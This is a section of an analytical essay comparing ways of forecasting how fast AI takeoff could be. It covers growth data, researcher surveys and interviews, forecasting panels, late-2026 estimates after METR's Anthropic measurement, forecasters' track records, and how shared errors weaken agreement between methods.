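Recent economic data show no sign of takeoff. US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to a revised government estimate that Axios reported in November. At that rate, output would double in about 16 years. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, a rate that would double it in about 33 years. One quarter's growth is noisy, but both figures are far below the 19% a year that Christiano's four-year doubling requires.

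During the same quarter, METR, working at Anthropic, found that AI progress there had roughly doubled in speed. The two findings are compatible because the wider economy lags behind the laboratories, which also means that economic output gives a late warning. If AI's output grows tenfold a year, it takes only about 13 months to rise from 1% of the rest of the economy's output to 12%, the level at which the first one-year doubling begins.

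Some growth forecasts imply a duration for takeoff. Roodman's model gives even odds of 30% annual growth by 2043, four years before its median date for the explosion. In Hanson's illustration, once the new growth mode has its first noticeable effect, the economy takes about six years to grow by a larger factor than in all of earlier history. Both durations start when the whole economy speeds up, but the multiplier models start when AI takes over coding or research at one company. To convert between them, a forecaster would need to know how long AI takes to spread from the laboratory to the economy and how much output an AI of a given ability can produce.

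Christiano's test gives only an order of events, so it can't be converted into a number of months, but some forecasts conflict with its definition of a slow takeoff. *Takeoff Forecast* puts about thirteen months between a superhuman coder in March 2027 and superintelligence. If superintelligence soon doubled world output within a year, there would be no time for output to double over four years first. The takeoff could still count as slow if superintelligence took several years to transform the economy.

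The discontinuity study's unit is more convenient because Davidson and Houlden also measure takeoff in years of progress at the old rate. They give a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress within one year. That gain would be as large as AI Impacts' smallest category of jump, although it could come from many small advances. The 118 years of human research in *Takeoff Forecast* are a different unit because they assume a fixed number of chips and researchers, while the past trend in AI includes rapid growth in both.

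## Surveys, interviews and forecasting panels

Every method so far relies on someone's judgment about which data matter and how far to extend them. A more direct approach is to ask people how fast takeoff will be. Researchers have asked thousands of AI scientists, a few dozen people at AI companies and universities, and people with good records in forecasting other subjects.

In most surveys about AI, people forecast when it will reach some milestone, and their answers can be misleading about takeoff. Suppose three people forecast when AI will automate research and when superintelligence will follow. One answers 2028 and 2050, another 2035 and 2036, and the last 2045 and 2046. The median dates, 2035 and 2046, are 11 years apart, but two of the three people expect takeoff to last one year. To learn about takeoff, researchers have to ask each person what will happen after a given starting point.

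### The AI Impacts survey

In the fall of 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). About 15% of the people contacted took part, and about 300 answered the questions on takeoff.

Those questions start from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents read an argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, better AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself. According to the argument, this feedback loop could, in less than five years, make technology advance "more than an order of magnitude faster". Respondents then rated how likely the argument was to be "broadly correct". In two other questions,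 they estimated how likely certain changes were within a few years or decades of HLMI.

| Question | Median in 2016 | Median in 2022 | Median in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the argument broadly correct? | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Does global technological progress speed up dramatically within 2 years of HLMI? | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Within 30 years? | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Is AI vastly better than humans at all professions within 2 years of HLMI? | 10% | 10% | 10% |
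| Within 30 years? | 50% | 60% | 60% |

The wording of the first question makes the answers hard to use. Someone who thinks the loop could make progress ten times faster, but probably won't, might still rate the argument as correct. The question is also about technology in general, which could speed up much less than AI research does.

Respondents also disagreed widely, which the median does not show. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in 2016, 26% of respondents gave the argument at most a 20% chance of being correct, 24% called it unlikely, 21% about even, 17% likely and 12% quite likely.

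The last two rows of the table are the closest to a takeoff forecast. A smooth curve through 10% at two years and 60% at 30 years reaches 50% at about 20 years. By contrast, Kokotajlo and Lifland expect superintelligence about nine months after AI can replace the best human researchers. The real difference is even larger, because the 20 years are counted from HLMI, a more demanding starting point that requires machines to beat people at every task, including physical work.

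But the 20-year gap could be largely due to how the survey framed the question. To estimate when HLMI would arrive, Grace and colleagues gave half the respondents fixed years and asked how likely HLMI was by each. They gave the other half fixed probabilities and asked how many years it would take to reach each. The median was 34 years in the first group and 17 in the second. The takeoff questions used only fixed years. If using fixed probabilities would have halved those answers too, the implied gap would be about ten years.

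Asking about occupations instead of tasks made an even bigger difference. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, but a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues could not explain the 69-year gap, but they suggest that some respondents may have been thinking about when employers would adopt AI, although the question told them not to.

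The forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, while the takeoff answers hardly changed in seven years. Researchers may have learned a lot from ChatGPT and similar systems about when AI would reach human level but little about what would happen afterwards. Or perhaps most respondents had never thought much about takeoff and answered from a general impression.

The survey also bears on whether chips would hold back AI researchers. Respondents estimated how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade with half as much of each input. They thought a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed it most, and that less researcher effort would have been among the changes that slowed it least. This supports a slower takeoff, since automating research adds labor but not chips. However, suspiciously many respondents answered that halving an input would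 have made no difference or would have stopped progress completely, so some probably misunderstood the question.

### Interviews with researchers

Interviewers can ask people what they mean by their answers, but they reach far fewer people than surveys do. In 2024 Owen interviewed eight researchers about which parts of AI research would be automated and when. Leibowich and colleagues asked five researchers about a scenario in which AI did all AI research. Their interviews appear to be the survey of five employees that Kokotajlo and Lifland used for one of their estimates of the multiplier of 25.

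Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) carried out a larger study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, in August and September 2025. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25, including seven current and four former employees of leading AI companies and nine academics. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could keep improving itself, but 16 raised technical reasons to doubt explosive growth.

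These answers don't show how long the interviewees expected takeoff to last. The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI building better AI ever faster, with exponential growth in capabilities and eventually no need for people. AI capabilities were already growing exponentially by many measures, so someone could accept this definition and expect takeoff to last either one year or twenty years.

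The reasons people gave are more informative. Most interviewees at the leading companies saw a fairly clear path to automated research through steady improvements, while academics more often thought it would require a conceptual breakthrough. In 11 interviews, people mentioned computing power as a possible limit, but some saw it as an engineering problem and others as a physical barrier to explosive growth.

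Fifteen people separated having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the difficulty was instead in telling good ideas from bad ones. A PhD student pointed out that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while AI models tend to learn what is typical. If so, progress could slow between automated coding and automated research, whereas in research-multiplier models it speeds up.

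The interviewees also disagreed about whether there would be a threshold. One company researcher thought progress would change once AI could reliably judge its own answers, because human time would then stop being a constraint. If so, takeoff would be hard to predict from past data. Another expected AI to act like a growing supply of labor, with no sharp transition, which fits a gradually rising research multiplier.

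Field and colleagues used an AI model, Claude, to sort people's positions for several of these comparisons, and a single author developed the themes. The exact counts therefore deserve less weight than the arguments.

### Forecasting panels

Forecasting panels get more precise answers by asking about events that somebody can check later. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs such panels, tried this for takeoff with eight experts in AI or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting competitions, mostly on questions about world events.

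METR asked experts and superforecasters how likely it was that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023. This would require progress three times as fast. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

The forecasters then answered again, assuming that AI had become better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, at 20.5%. The two groups therefore disagreed mainly about whether such AI would arrive in time, and much less about how it would affect the pace of research.

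Both conditional answers are surprisingly low, given that in *Takeoff Forecast* even a superhuman coder makes software progress five times as fast. But a fast takeoff could easily miss METR's deadline. The last two-year period that counts begins in January 2027, so a company that progressed at the old pace throughout 2027 would have to go five times as fast in 2028 to qualify. METR's question also counts growth in physical computing power, which both groups thought unlikely to accelerate much.

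The participants' explanations show that they understood the question differently. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI would match people in all areas, while superforecasters were split on this. Even assuming the acceleration, experts gave much higher chances than superforecasters of extreme consequences, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year. The two groups therefore disagreed about how fast the world would change even when they agreed about the pace of research.

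The institute's larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, asks mostly about dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on answers from April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happens, their median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Without that condition, AGI becomes more likely than not by about 2057.

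The panel's definition of AGI also tends to make its forecasts later. The system has to be on sale, outperform 90% of professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical, and cost no more than five times as much as a person. An AI that a company kept for its own research wouldn't count. Of the 25 people Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve their best research systems for internal use. A software intelligence explosion could therefore be well under way before any system met the panel's definition.

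Still, two of the panel's answers together suggest a slow takeoff. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, about 20 years before AGI. The superforecasters' median dates were 2028 and 2047. The difference between two medians may not match the typical forecaster's gap, but people who expect automated coding to set off a powerful feedback loop would be unlikely to forecast a gap of two decades.

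### FutureSearch's answers to the questions of *AI 2027*

*Takeoff Forecast* provides the cleanest comparison between a multiplier model and human judgment. Kokotajlo and Lifland put some of their own questions to professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch. Four estimated the step from superhuman coder (SC) to superhuman AI researcher (SAR), and three estimated the step from SAR to superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR). They used the same milestones as the model, so differences in definition can't explain why their answers differ from the model's.

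| Median estimate | Model | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 0.3 years | 0.55 years |
| SAR to SIAR | 0.3 years | 1 year |
| SAR to SIAR with human researchers only | 19 years | 11.5 years |

FutureSearch's forecasters expected the two steps together to take about 19 months, compared with about seven in the model. As the last row shows, they thought people could get from SAR to SIAR faster than Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated, but they expected AI to take three times as long as those two estimated.

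The average speedup, which is the human-only time divided by the calendar time, is about 60 for the model and 12 for FutureSearch. The model's multiplier starts this step at 25 and rises to 250, so the forecasters expected AI to speed up research much less than the model does. They may also have allowed for delays that the model left out, such as the time it takes to train each new AI.

These ratios are very rough because they use medians from three people, and the forecasters' range for the step was 0.1 to 2.1 years. The forecasters also estimated the second step on the assumption that SAR arrives in 2027. Someone who thinks this very unlikely has to imagine a world in which AI has already progressed surprisingly fast, which may be why the forecasters' answers are so much shorter than those of the AI authors.

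The model also relies on opinion, since its multipliers come from small surveys about colleagues, chips and hypothetical workforces. It differs from direct forecasts partly because its surveys ask people for the inputs to a takeoff forecast rather than the result. People can relate the inputs to their experience more easily, but errors in the inputs multiply, as they probably did in the five employees' separate estimates. Someone who estimates a duration directly can allow for unknown delays, but if the estimate is wrong, other people will find it harder to locate the mistake.

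### Forecasts in late 2026

Several well-known forecasters published new estimates after METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

| Forecaster | What they forecast | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | AI much better than humans at almost everything, which people would have little chance of controlling | About one in three within a year |
| Lifland and colleagues | SAR | Likely in 2027 |
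| The same group | TED-AI, which matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |

Christiano's estimate comes from an interview quoted by thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. His estimate and the one from Lifland's group both assume that nobody slows development down. Sentinel, a forecasting group, previously expected superhuman AI in 2031, according to Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*. Patel made his prediction in an essay quoted in The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*.

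Only some of these forecasts imply a takeoff speed. AI still depended on human researchers when Christiano spoke, so in the scenario he gave a one-in-three chance, AI would have to both automate research and become superintelligent within a single year. In 2018 he had expected a slow takeoff. If superintelligence arrived within a year and soon transformed the economy, takeoff would be fast by his doubling test.

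The estimates from Lifland and colleagues also imply a fast takeoff. A TED-AI would match the best AI researchers, so it can hardly arrive before SAR. If there is a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, then, given that SAR arrives in 2027, the chance that TED-AI follows it within the same year must be at least as high. Patel's forecast is compatible with this, but also with a takeoff that starts in 2027 and lasts three years.

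Mowshowitz thinks a SAR would quickly lead to TED-AI or superintelligence. He disagrees with Lifland's group mainly about when a SAR will arrive. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028.

Other forecasters are less willing to estimate takeoff speed. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, gives a 50% chance in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge work by 2034. But he calls the speed of self-improvement one of the biggest blank spots in his thinking, and says it could stall for lack of chips or "go vertical". He gives only a 50% chance that AI would be doing half of all knowledge work within ten years of being able to do 90% of it. Someone who measures takeoff by its effect on employment could therefore agree with him about the technology and still forecast a slow takeoff.

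These six forecasts are much less independent than they appear. METR's report was the biggest influence on Lifland's group, and Christiano named it as one of two recent surprises, along with AI's results in mathematics and computer science. If METR has overestimated the acceleration, several of the forecasts are wrong for the same reason. Mowshowitz objects that people should have changed their minds months earlier, because the report mostly confirmed what AI companies had already said.

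The same forecasters have also changed their dates repeatedly. *AI 2027* put superintelligence at the end of 2027. In December 2025 the group's new model moved it to 2034, as The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* reported. By April 2026 Kokotajlo's median for automated coding had moved earlier by about a year and a half. In November Lifland moved his median for SAR from about 2030 to 2027.

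Some of the forecast changes were based on impressions rather than new data. In April, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one year. The AI Futures Project attributes this to the impressiveness of one new model, Claude Opus 4.6. With his four-month doubling time, this change alone makes the forecast arrival of an Automated Coder about six months earlier.

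### The track record

None of these takeoff forecasts can be scored yet, so the main evidence of their reliability is the forecasters' records on other questions. In most of those records, the forecasters underestimated AI.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a test of hard programming problems | Panel experts: 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
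| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | Panel experts: 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI authors: about 2054 | Apparently in September 2026 |

The programming result comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The miss is less dramatic than it looks, because the test had only 15 problems and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five. The institute had earlier found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

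The last two rows come from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The mathematics forecast is from a December 2024 wave of the AI Impacts survey, which covered more than 1,000 researchers. In the 2023 wave, respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve such problems, three years longer than they expected HLMI to take. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, less than two years after the later survey.

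Todd found that superforecasters and the public made the largest errors, AI experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that when these company heads predicted something within six months, it usually took six to 18 months. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, however, compares 38 forecasts made in 2022 that came due by mid-2025 and finds that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. That tournament also covered pandemics, climate change and nuclear war, so general forecasting skill may have mattered more there than it does for AI.

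Forecasters did better on the economy. Most correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by late 2026. They underestimated AI technology and its sales, but not how quickly it would transform the whole economy.

A forecaster can be wrong about next year's benchmark scores because of a mistaken trend and still be right about how much AI labor can achieve without more chips, so the panels' takeoff forecasts are not necessarily too slow as well. But one of the errors Todd found in his own forecasts would also affect takeoff forecasts. He had treated a rise in a test score from 2% to 4% as tiny, when it can take as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. People who think this way will tend to underestimate any process that accelerates.

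Selection and incentives affect the groups differently. Researchers who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join AI companies, where people discuss self-improvement openly and can see unreleased models. Their employers also benefit when investors expect rapid progress. Academics told Field and colleagues that their profession rewards skepticism, and one said that anyone who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The superforecasters have less at stake, but most know less about AI research.

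Christiano's case shows how hard it can be to tell which views a person's incentives favor. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) notes that he sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the US government's center for AI standards. He also founded an AI safety nonprofit. OpenAI might benefit if people believe its technology will soon be extremely powerful, but it is unlikely to benefit from his view that companies should pause.

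Asking more people doesn't remove errors they have in common. If n forecasts are equally reliable and their errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging them is only as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.8, five forecasters are worth about 1.2 independent ones. Even at 0.1, the roughly 300 AI authors who answered the takeoff questions are worth only about ten. A large survey can therefore measure quite precisely what AI researchers believe without being a precise forecast of takeoff.

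## How the methods' results compare

The methods forecast different things, so the table lists durations first (such as a thirteen-month takeoff), then estimates of acceleration, then arrival dates (such as an economic explosion in 2047). The ranges include 80% intervals, single probabilities and the spread between versions of a method, depending on what the forecasters published.

| Method | Output | Central estimate | Range | Feedback modeled? | Main inputs |
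|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research multipliers, 2025 | Duration, SC to ASI | 13 months | 3 months to over 70 years | Yes | Human-only times, guessed multipliers |
| AI Futures Model, 2025, with Lifland's adjustments | Duration, AC to ASI | 2 years | 30% under 1 year, 20% over 10 | Yes | Coding automation, research taste, chips |
| Compute-centric model, 2023 | Duration, AI doing 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | 3 years | 25% under 1 year, 20% over 10 | Yes, including hardware | Training compute, returns to research |
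| FutureSearch forecasters | Duration, SC to SIAR | 19 months | 0.1 to 2.1 years for the second step | Left to each forecaster | Judgment of three or four people |
| Survey of AI authors, 2023 | Duration, human-level machines to AI vastly better at all professions | About 20 years | 10% within 2 years, 60% within 30 | Left to each respondent | Judgment of about 300 people |
| Returns to research, 2025 | Progress within one year during a software intelligence explosion | 60% chance of at least 3 normal years | 20% chance of at least 10 | Yes | r, starting speed, limits of software |
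| Pilot panel, 2025 | Chance of six years' progress in two, before 2029 | 20% (experts), 8% (superforecasters) | 20.5% and 18% if AI beats researchers on month-long projects | Left to each forecaster | Judgment of 18 people |
| Measurement at Anthropic, 2026 | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times | 1.3 to 3 times | No | Benchmark scores, internal data |
| Growth modes | Doubling time of the world economy in the next mode | 2.3 weeks | Under 3 weeks to 4 years in another version | No | World output over two million years |
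| Coding-uplift trend, August 2026 | Date of AC | May 2028 | September 2027 to April 2030 | No | Staff surveys, trials, guessed target |
| Six methods, November 2026 | Date of SAR | 2027 | February 2027 to mid-2028 | By some | Mostly data from Anthropic |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Date of AGI | 2050 | 25% by 2039 | Left to each forecaster | Judgment of AI experts |
| Accelerating growth | Date when output becomes infinite | 2047 | Standard error of 8 years | Yes | World output since 10,000 BC |

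Subtracting one row's date from another's doesn't give a takeoff speed, because two dates give a duration only if both come from the same person or the same simulation. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 and infinite output in 2047 are 20 years apart, but those dates come from methods that give different start dates for takeoff, so the gap isn't anyone's forecast of how long takeoff lasts. The two rows about world output can't be converted without an estimate of how quickly businesses would adopt the new AI, which neither growth model includes.

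The pace measured at Anthropic doesn't determine a duration either, because it could stay the same or keep rising. Ten years of normal progress would take five years at a steady pace of 2, but only one and a half years if the pace started at 2 and doubled every six months. The pilot panel's question is easier to relate to the measurement. If the baselines are similar, a company that kept up a pace of 2 throughout 2027 would have to average 4 in 2028 to fit six years of progress into those two years.

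The most useful direct comparison is between the research multipliers and the returns to research. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* roughly calculates about a 20% chance of a takeoff faster than Kokotajlo and Lifland's median scenario. Their forecast is therefore toward the fast end of the economic model's range, but well inside it.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* reports that the same model gives a 60% chance that three years of progress would take a year or less, and a 40% chance that it would take four months or less. So about two thirds of the simulations that cover three years of progress within a year do it within four months. The main uncertainty in this model is whether progress accelerates much at all, because when it does, it usually becomes very fast.

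### Six forecasts of one milestone

On November 10, 2026, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project forecast SAR with several methods. This is the fullest comparison so far, and it avoids most problems with definitions because every method forecasts the same milestone. The team published quickly and warned that the modeling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

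| Method | Forecast for SAR | What it extrapolates or assumes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered | February 2027 | Keeps only simulations that match METR's result |
| Research taste | July or September 2027 | The recent pace continues; the date depends on whether the forecast allows for uncertain settings |
| Uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 | Each point on the capabilities index adds more uplift than the last |
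| Automation levels | Late 2027 | Anthropic's graph of how much of its research work AI does |
| Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 | Software progress alone sustains an explosion |
| Labor uplift | Mid-2028 | Anthropic staff's estimates of their own productivity |

The extrapolations of research taste, labor uplift and automation levels all leave out any further speedup from automation, yet two of the three still give 2027. So the 2027 forecast doesn't require progress to become faster than it was at Anthropic in 2026, as long as that pace was real and the forecasters have judged the distance to SAR correctly.

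Labor uplift gives the latest date, although its numbers are the most impressive. Staff estimates rose from 4 times in April to 12 times in October. At that rate, they would be in the hundreds by mid-2028, which suggests the method sets a very demanding target for SAR. Lifland and colleagues think an exponential may be too conservative for this measure and the self-reports may be too optimistic. These errors would partly cancel out, but nobody knows how large either is.

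The forecast based on uplift per ECI point is December using the staff's estimates. It moves up to July if AI is assumed to have provided no meaningful automation a year earlier, because all the help must then have arrived within twelve months, which means AI's usefulness grew faster.

### How the filtered model works

The AI Futures Model gives the earliest date for SAR. Each run of the model draws its settings at random and produces a history of AI progress. Lifland and colleagues did not change the model or the probabilities of its settings, but counted only the runs that matched a 1.7-times speedup from AI in November 2026. Half of those runs reach SAR by about February 2027.

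This filter selects for settings that make automation fast, because runs in which AI improves slowly at research rarely reach 1.7 so soon. In the median run that passes the filter, AI's research taste already matched that of the company's median researcher in September 2026. The simpler taste extrapolation usually starts from a lower level and leaves out further automation, so its dates are five to seven months later.

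The forecasters then added a second condition, that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026. This moves the forecast later. The November speedup is already fixed at 1.7, so a higher speedup in May means slower growth over the next six months. Most of the runs that reach 1.7 in November start below 1.2 in May and grow faster.

The table shows how long it would take for AI to make progress five times as fast if AI's contribution (the speedup minus 1) kept growing at whatever rate took it to 0.7 in November. The May figures of 1.05 and 1.4 are only for comparison.

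| Speedup in May 2026 | Speedup in November 2026 | AI's contribution doubles every | Months from November until the speedup is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1.7 | 1.6 months | 4 |
| 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.3 months | 8 |
| 1.4 | 1.7 | 7.4 months | 19 |

The simulation is more complicated, but it is sensitive to the same thing. A modest error in the May estimate, which would be easy to make when AI's contribution was small, can change the waiting time by most of a year. Mowshowitz similarly warns on thezvi that past observations are noisy and that small differences in acceleration can produce dramatic differences in dates.

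Mixed evidence about AI's starting level of research taste is another reason for caution about the February date. If AI's research taste was below a median researcher's in September, many of the runs that passed the filter started with that level set too high. The forecasters said only that SAR was likely at some point in 2027.

### Why the model missed the speedup

Filtering can find the right settings only if the rest of the model is sound, and the model's August forecasts give some reason to doubt that. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive, fewer than 4% of runs reached a speedup of 1.7 by November, and the new forecast relies on runs like the few that did.

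An unlikely result doesn't prove a model wrong, especially if the measurement is uncertain. Someone who trusted the model completely would start from odds of 4 to 96 that the speedup was that large. To reach even odds, they would need METR's result to be 24 times as likely if the speedup was that large as if it wasn't. If the result was only ten times as likely, they would reach 29%. METR's range was wide and much of its evidence is secret, so its result is probably not strong enough to justify a factor of 24. But Lifland and colleagues had other evidence, and they concluded that the model was wrong somewhere, which makes its earlier 4% a poor starting point.

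Their attempt to find the mistake was highly preliminary and led to no strong conclusions. They tried new settings and changes to the model's structure, and one of their top candidates for the mistake concerns coding as AI approaches the Automated Coder (AC) milestone. This would fit the model's history, because the group lowered its estimate of how much AI helps before full automation when it replaced the *AI 2027* models. METR's result is evidence against that change.

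Out-of-date inputs may also have contributed. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that they had become more confident in the model, but Halstead warned that its data on inputs such as computing power dated from the previous December. He also thought the model might miss a burst of progress in 2026 from rumored untapped gains in pretraining, the stage in which an AI system learns from a huge collection of text and other data. If that was the cause, part of the acceleration would have happened without help from AI, and changing the model's estimate of automation would be the wrong correction.

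Davidson erred mainly by underestimating how much research labor more capable AI would provide. He argues that people who doubt AI supplied that much labor should conclude that research effort now produces more progress than they thought, because something must explain the faster pace. That conclusion doesn't follow if other inputs, such as hiring or computing power for experiments, also grew faster.

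Like the AI Futures Project, METR's team and Ryan Greenblatt had expected much less, according to thezvi. The miss therefore reflects what most people who study the question believed in the summer of 2026 more than it reflects a problem specific to research-multiplier models.

### Objections to the new forecasts

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) bases a criticism on the exception in Davidson's argument. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause of the acceleration, but not faster growth in the compute Anthropic used for experiments. A company whose researchers suddenly become more productive has a good reason to give them more chips, so Tadepalli thinks experiment compute has very probably grown faster than trend.

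Using a model by Greenblatt, Tadepalli calculates that twice the usual experiment compute would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. That would explain about a third of a 1.9-fold acceleration, if the causes' effects multiply. Tadepalli expects experiment compute to matter about as much as help from AI. By the same formula, an equal split would require nearly three times the usual compute, which is possible but assumes more growth than his example does. Anthropic could settle much of this question by publishing how its experiment compute has grown.

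Tadepalli also doubts the staff's reports of a twelvefold uplift. His own earlier analysis used a sevenfold increase in each researcher's speed. He now points out that a company with a sevenfold uplift should be willing to lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, before giving up its best AI. The share of researchers is so high because adding workers helps less than making each worker faster. If a company needs 49 times as many people to match a sevenfold gain in speed, one in 49 of its researchers working with the AI could match the full staff working without it.

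When OpenAI surveyed its own researchers, the median respondent said they would give up 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its staff to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts these answers into an uplift of about 1.3 and an overall acceleration of only 1.10 to 1.12 times, though he expects the true effect to be somewhat larger.

The question is better than asking people how many times more productive they are, because it makes them think about what they would lose. But it compares a newer AI system with GPT-5.2, which was already useful, so the 1.3 leaves out the help researchers would still get from the older model. The figure is also for OpenAI, where the internal capabilities index had sped up much less than Anthropic's. It is good evidence that self-reports of 12 are inflated, but weaker evidence that Anthropic's real uplift was close to 1.3.

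Google DeepMind's recovery also supports Tadepalli's view. In spring 2026, its public models were far behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's. By November they were competitive again, although the company's own data showed no large acceleration from AI. If help from the best internal models were now decisive, a company with weaker models should have fallen further behind. However, catching up is easier than leading, and the companies' unreleased models may still differ widely in capability.

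Mowshowitz, whose odds for SAR in 2027 are a little below even, accepts more of the new evidence. But he writes in *AI #194*, on thezvi, that there has been too much updating, and he advises readers to prepare for both a chaotic 2027 and a mostly normal-looking 2029. His disagreement with Lifland's group is fairly small. Neither outcome would surprise a forecaster at 45% or one at 60%, and we would learn very little from one year's result about which was better calibrated.

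The redactions make all these disputes harder to resolve. Even Cotra, who works at METR and finds the acceleration dramatic, called for "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

### What agreement between methods is worth

Five of the six methods in the November comparison give a date in 2027, which looks like strong support for that year. Three months earlier, similar agreement between time horizon, coding uplift and revenue had made Kokotajlo slightly more confident in his date for AC. Progress relative to the *AI 2027* scenario also roughly agreed, putting AC in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace and in early 2028 at 60%.

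By November, Kokotajlo and his co-authors expected SAR in 2027. That was earlier than the May 2028 date his simple uplift calculation had given for AC, even though SAR is a harder milestone.

He couldn't have foreseen this from the three methods' agreement in August, because the methods differ only in how they estimate the effective compute an AC would need. The AI Futures Model then calculates when a company will have that much, using the same assumptions about chips, researchers and automation each time. If all three methods put AC 21 months away and progress turned out to be twice as fast, all three estimates would drop to 10.5 months and still agree.

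Suppose that each method has an error of its own, typically six months, and that all three also share an error of typically twelve months. The dates would differ by only a few months, since the shared error moves them together. Someone who took the methods to be independent would calculate that their average was accurate to about 6/√3 ≈ 3.5 months. The true figure is

√(12² + 6²/3) ≈ 12.5 months.

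Two more methods with the same shared error would improve this only to 12.3.

Kokotajlo sensibly chose his inputs before he saw the dates they produced, but Lifland had already seen results from the simple uplift model when he chose his uplift settings. Choosing inputs blind prevents a forecaster from adjusting each method until it gives the expected answer, but it doesn't help if a general feeling that AC is about two years away influences every guess.

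Two older forecasts went wrong in the same way. Cotra's 2020 forecast of transformative AI compared training runs with the human brain, and Davidson's 2023 takeoff model used a similar approach. A retrospective by Scott Alexander, quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, found that both predicted spending and the price of computing quite well but assumed algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, when the real figure was about 200%. Cotra's estimate came mainly from one paper about one image-recognition system.

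A thousandfold gain in efficiency takes 26 years at 30% growth a year and a little over six at 200%. Davidson's model originally gave a median of about 2040 for human-level AI, and the AI Futures Project found that newer data moved this to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The model's structure may have been fine, but agreement between two forecasts that used the same bad input did not make either more reliable.

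The methods in current use share data, authors and finish lines in several ways.

| Methods | What they share |
|---|---|
| Filtered AI Futures Model and taste extrapolation | The second is a simplified version of the first, which also helps to choose its settings |
| Filtered model, taste extrapolation and many of the personal forecasts of November 2026 | METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic |
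| Labor uplift and the December version of uplift per ECI point | Self-reports by Anthropic staff |
| Time horizon, coding uplift and revenue in August 2026 | The same forecasters, finish line and projection of effective compute |
| AI Futures Model and METR's smaller model | Most of their structure |
| Research multipliers of 2025 and the returns-to-research model | Davidson's form of diminishing returns |

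The forecasters are also socially connected. Mother Jones describes the people who worry most about extreme AI risks as a small world, in which Cotra and Christiano, for example, are married. If five of them become alarmed in the same week, they may all be reacting to the same report, though their forecasts could still be right.

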